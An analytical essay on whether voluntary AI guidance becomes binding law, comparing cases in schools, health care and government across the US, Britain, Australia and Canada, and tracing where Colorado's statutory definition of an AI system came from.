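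*Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) cites a consultancy's view that voluntary expectations are turning into legal ones. That is true of some subjects, such as testing. But the 2024 guardrails were mainly about high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, while the new rules apply to a handful of developers. An Australian employer that uses AI to reject applicants would still not have to follow the old guardrails. The breach is the kind of external shock that Cortez expected to reopen a settled policy. It reopened the question of regulation in general rather than the contents of the standard.

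### Laws that displace guidance

The Texas act also "supersedes and preempts" any ordinance, resolution, rule or other regulation that a political subdivision of the state adopts on the use of AI. School districts are political subdivisions in Texas, so the provision, read literally, might override a district's own rules on chatbots. Courts could well read it more narrowly, as a limit on cities that want to regulate companies.

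Texas faced the same risk from the federal government. When Governor Greg Abbott signed the act in June 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In a message from the Office of the Texas Governor, Abbott said he was signing because it was "unclear what federal law may ultimately say". The Senate removed the ban from its bill the following month, but Executive Order 14365 has since renewed federal pressure on state laws.

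### Schools, health care and government offices

The table applies the five routes to cases from the three sectors. "Months" is the time between the two documents.

| Case | First document | Successor | Months | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio schools | State toolkit, February 2024 | Law requiring districts to adopt a policy, June 2025 | 16 | Guidance mandate |
| Virginia schools | Guidelines under an executive order, January 2024 | Law requiring policies consistent with state guidance, 2026 | More than 24 | Guidance mandate |
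| New York City schools | Draft guidance, March 2026 | One-year moratorium, September 2026 | 6 | None: the department reversed itself |
| English schools | Policy paper, March 2023 | Generative AI in the statutory safeguarding guidance, September 2025 | 30 | Partial copying, for safety only |
| Suppliers to English schools | Product expectations, January 2025 | Proposed certification scheme, November 2026 | 22 | Substitution so far |
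| AI scribes in England | NHS England advice, April 2025 | Looser advice, July 2026 | 15 | Substitution |
| American software that supports doctors' decisions | FDA guidance, September 2022 | Looser guidance, January 2026 | 40 | Substitution: the statute did not change |
| AI messages to patients in California | WHO guidance, January 2024 | State law, September 2024 | 8 | No link shown |
| British records of government algorithms | Voluntary standard, November 2021 | Compulsory for central departments, February 2024 | 27 | Copying, into an internal directive |
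| Australian public service | Interim guidance, July 2023 | Mandatory policy for agencies, September 2024 | 14 | Partial copying, into an internal directive |
| Canadian public service | Guide, September 2023 | Revised guides | No binding successor after 39 | Substitution, beside an older directive on automated decisions |

Only three of the eleven cases ended in a statute. Ohio's and Virginia's statutes require someone to write a policy, and California's has no known connection to the WHO's guidance. No legislature in these cases enacted the advice that teachers or doctors had first received.

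Governments copied their guidance into binding rules most fully when the rules applied to their own departments. The time between guidance and binding law is harder to interpret. New York's six months reflect a political campaign, and the FDA's 40 months include a change of president, so neither figure measures how long guidance takes to become binding.

### How to tell whether guidance influenced a law

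Shared wording is useful evidence of borrowing because two drafters are unlikely to choose the same unusual phrases by chance. LexBlog finds that Colorado's 2024 act and NIST define an AI system in generally similar ways, and says this is to be expected because the act refers to the NIST framework elsewhere. A closer comparison suggests that Colorado's definition came from another source.

| | NIST framework (January 2023) | OECD (November 2023) | EU AI Act (2024) | Colorado act (2024) |
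|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "a given set of objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "any explicit or implicit objective" |
| Process | "can … generate outputs" | "infers, from the input it receives" | "infers, from the input it receives" | "infers from the inputs the system receives" |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | content, decisions, predictions, recommendations |
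| Surroundings | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | "physical or virtual" |

Colorado's definition is closer to the OECD's than to NIST's on all four points. Although the law names NIST's guidance document, its drafters evidently took the definition from the OECD's 2023 text, or from something that had already copied it, such as the EU's act.

NIST had adapted its definition partly from the OECD's 2019 version, so all four texts share a source. Texas defines an AI system consistently with Colorado, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, so Texan legislators may have borrowed the OECD's wording without consulting an OECD document. Colorado has since dropped that wording. Its 2026 act regulates "automated decision-making technology", with a new definition that covers software processing personal data to help make decisions about individuals.

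When a law and earlier guidance share a definition, that shows where the law's wording came from but not why legislators regulated. Borrowing a definition saves drafters time and avoids an argument. Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination, which mattered far more to companies than the definition did, did not come from the OECD's definition. Legislators also don't always need a definition. Schwab and colleagues found that definitions of general-purpose AI are more common in guidance and strategies than in binding law.

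Drafters' statements, such as the preamble to the EU's act, can supply the missing reason. These statements still need checking against the law's text. Ohio's legislators, for example, took up a coalition's recommendation but left out its list of contents. Timing is the weakest of these kinds of evidence because a legislature passes hundreds of laws a year, and some will follow any given document by chance.

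A better test would compare places that issued guidance with places that did not. Guidance is not a necessary step, since China made binding rules for generative AI without a period of guidance first. Nor is it sufficient, because Britain and Canada have had guidance for more than three years without passing a general AI statute. Drawing more from a comparison of countries is hard because nearly every rich country has issued guidance. Those that issued it early may also have been more interested in AI, and so more likely to legislate anyway.

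American states would make a fairer comparison, since they published school guidance at different times under similar constitutions. If the states that published early were also quicker to pass laws, even after allowing for how many AI bills each had considered before its guidance, that would be decent evidence that guidance helps bring about binding law. If they were slower, guidance may have reduced the pressure to legislate.

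### Does guidance prepare law or delay it?

Some writers say soft law can both lead to binding law and prevent it. In *From Soft Law to Soft Power*, a study of Singapore and Japan, Hagemann lists among its benefits that it can lay "consensus-based foundations" for later governance and forestall "knee jerk reactions from political forces". Hagemann works on AI policy at IBM, and a centre for industry self-regulation funded the study. A company could reasonably want both effects, but preventing a law is a benefit only if the law would have been bad.

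Guidance may help a government prepare a law, because people learn from using it. A ministry that has advised schools for two years should know which rules they found impossible to follow. Companies that already follow the guidance may also support a law, because it would impose the same costs on competitors that don't. Britain's algorithm records fit this account fairly well, since the government used the form for two years before making it compulsory.

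*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a comparison of AI regulation in five jurisdictions, warns that voluntary rules may delay binding law. People who mistake voluntary rules for law may believe they have protection they lack, which would give them less reason to demand a real law, and companies could present voluntary promises as if they were law. The Canadian and Australian cases seem to support this warning, because both governments promised binding rules, published voluntary ones and then failed to deliver the binding ones.

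In both countries, however, other causes explain the failure at least as well. Canada's bill died when the parliamentary session ended, after years of trouble in committee. Australian ministers wanted investment, and they defended their change of course by citing existing laws, not the voluntary standard. Guidance may have made the decision more comfortable. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia now has a national AI plan* describes an approach that begins with clarifying existing laws, and the government already had new guidance to offer alongside it. But nobody has shown that Australia would have kept the guardrails if it had never published a voluntary version.

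American school laws are a more convincing example of delay, although the delay comes from laws that require districts to write policies, not from the original guidance. A legislature that passes such a law can tell parents it has acted, and may feel less need to decide whether a chatbot can mark an essay. These laws need not be the last step, since Oklahoma's legislators did decide some of these questions in 2026.

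Guidance does not always lead to binding law. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* describes a shift from soft to binding rules at "an unprecedented pace", but of the five measures it covers, which were selected for their binding force, only the EU's and China's were in force by mid-2026. President Trump had revoked the American order, Canada's bill had lapsed and Brazil's had not passed. A binding Colorado law named the voluntary NIST framework, but the framework has lasted longer than the law.

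On this evidence, guidance influences the wording of laws more than whether legislators pass them, which depended more on elections, court orders and a hacked health portal. Australia will soon provide another test, because its government intends to legislate in early 2027. If the bill reuses the 2024 guardrails on testing, records and human control, the abandoned proposal will have shaped the law. If it contains only security rules for the largest developers, the voluntary standard will not have led to binding rules for ordinary Australian businesses.
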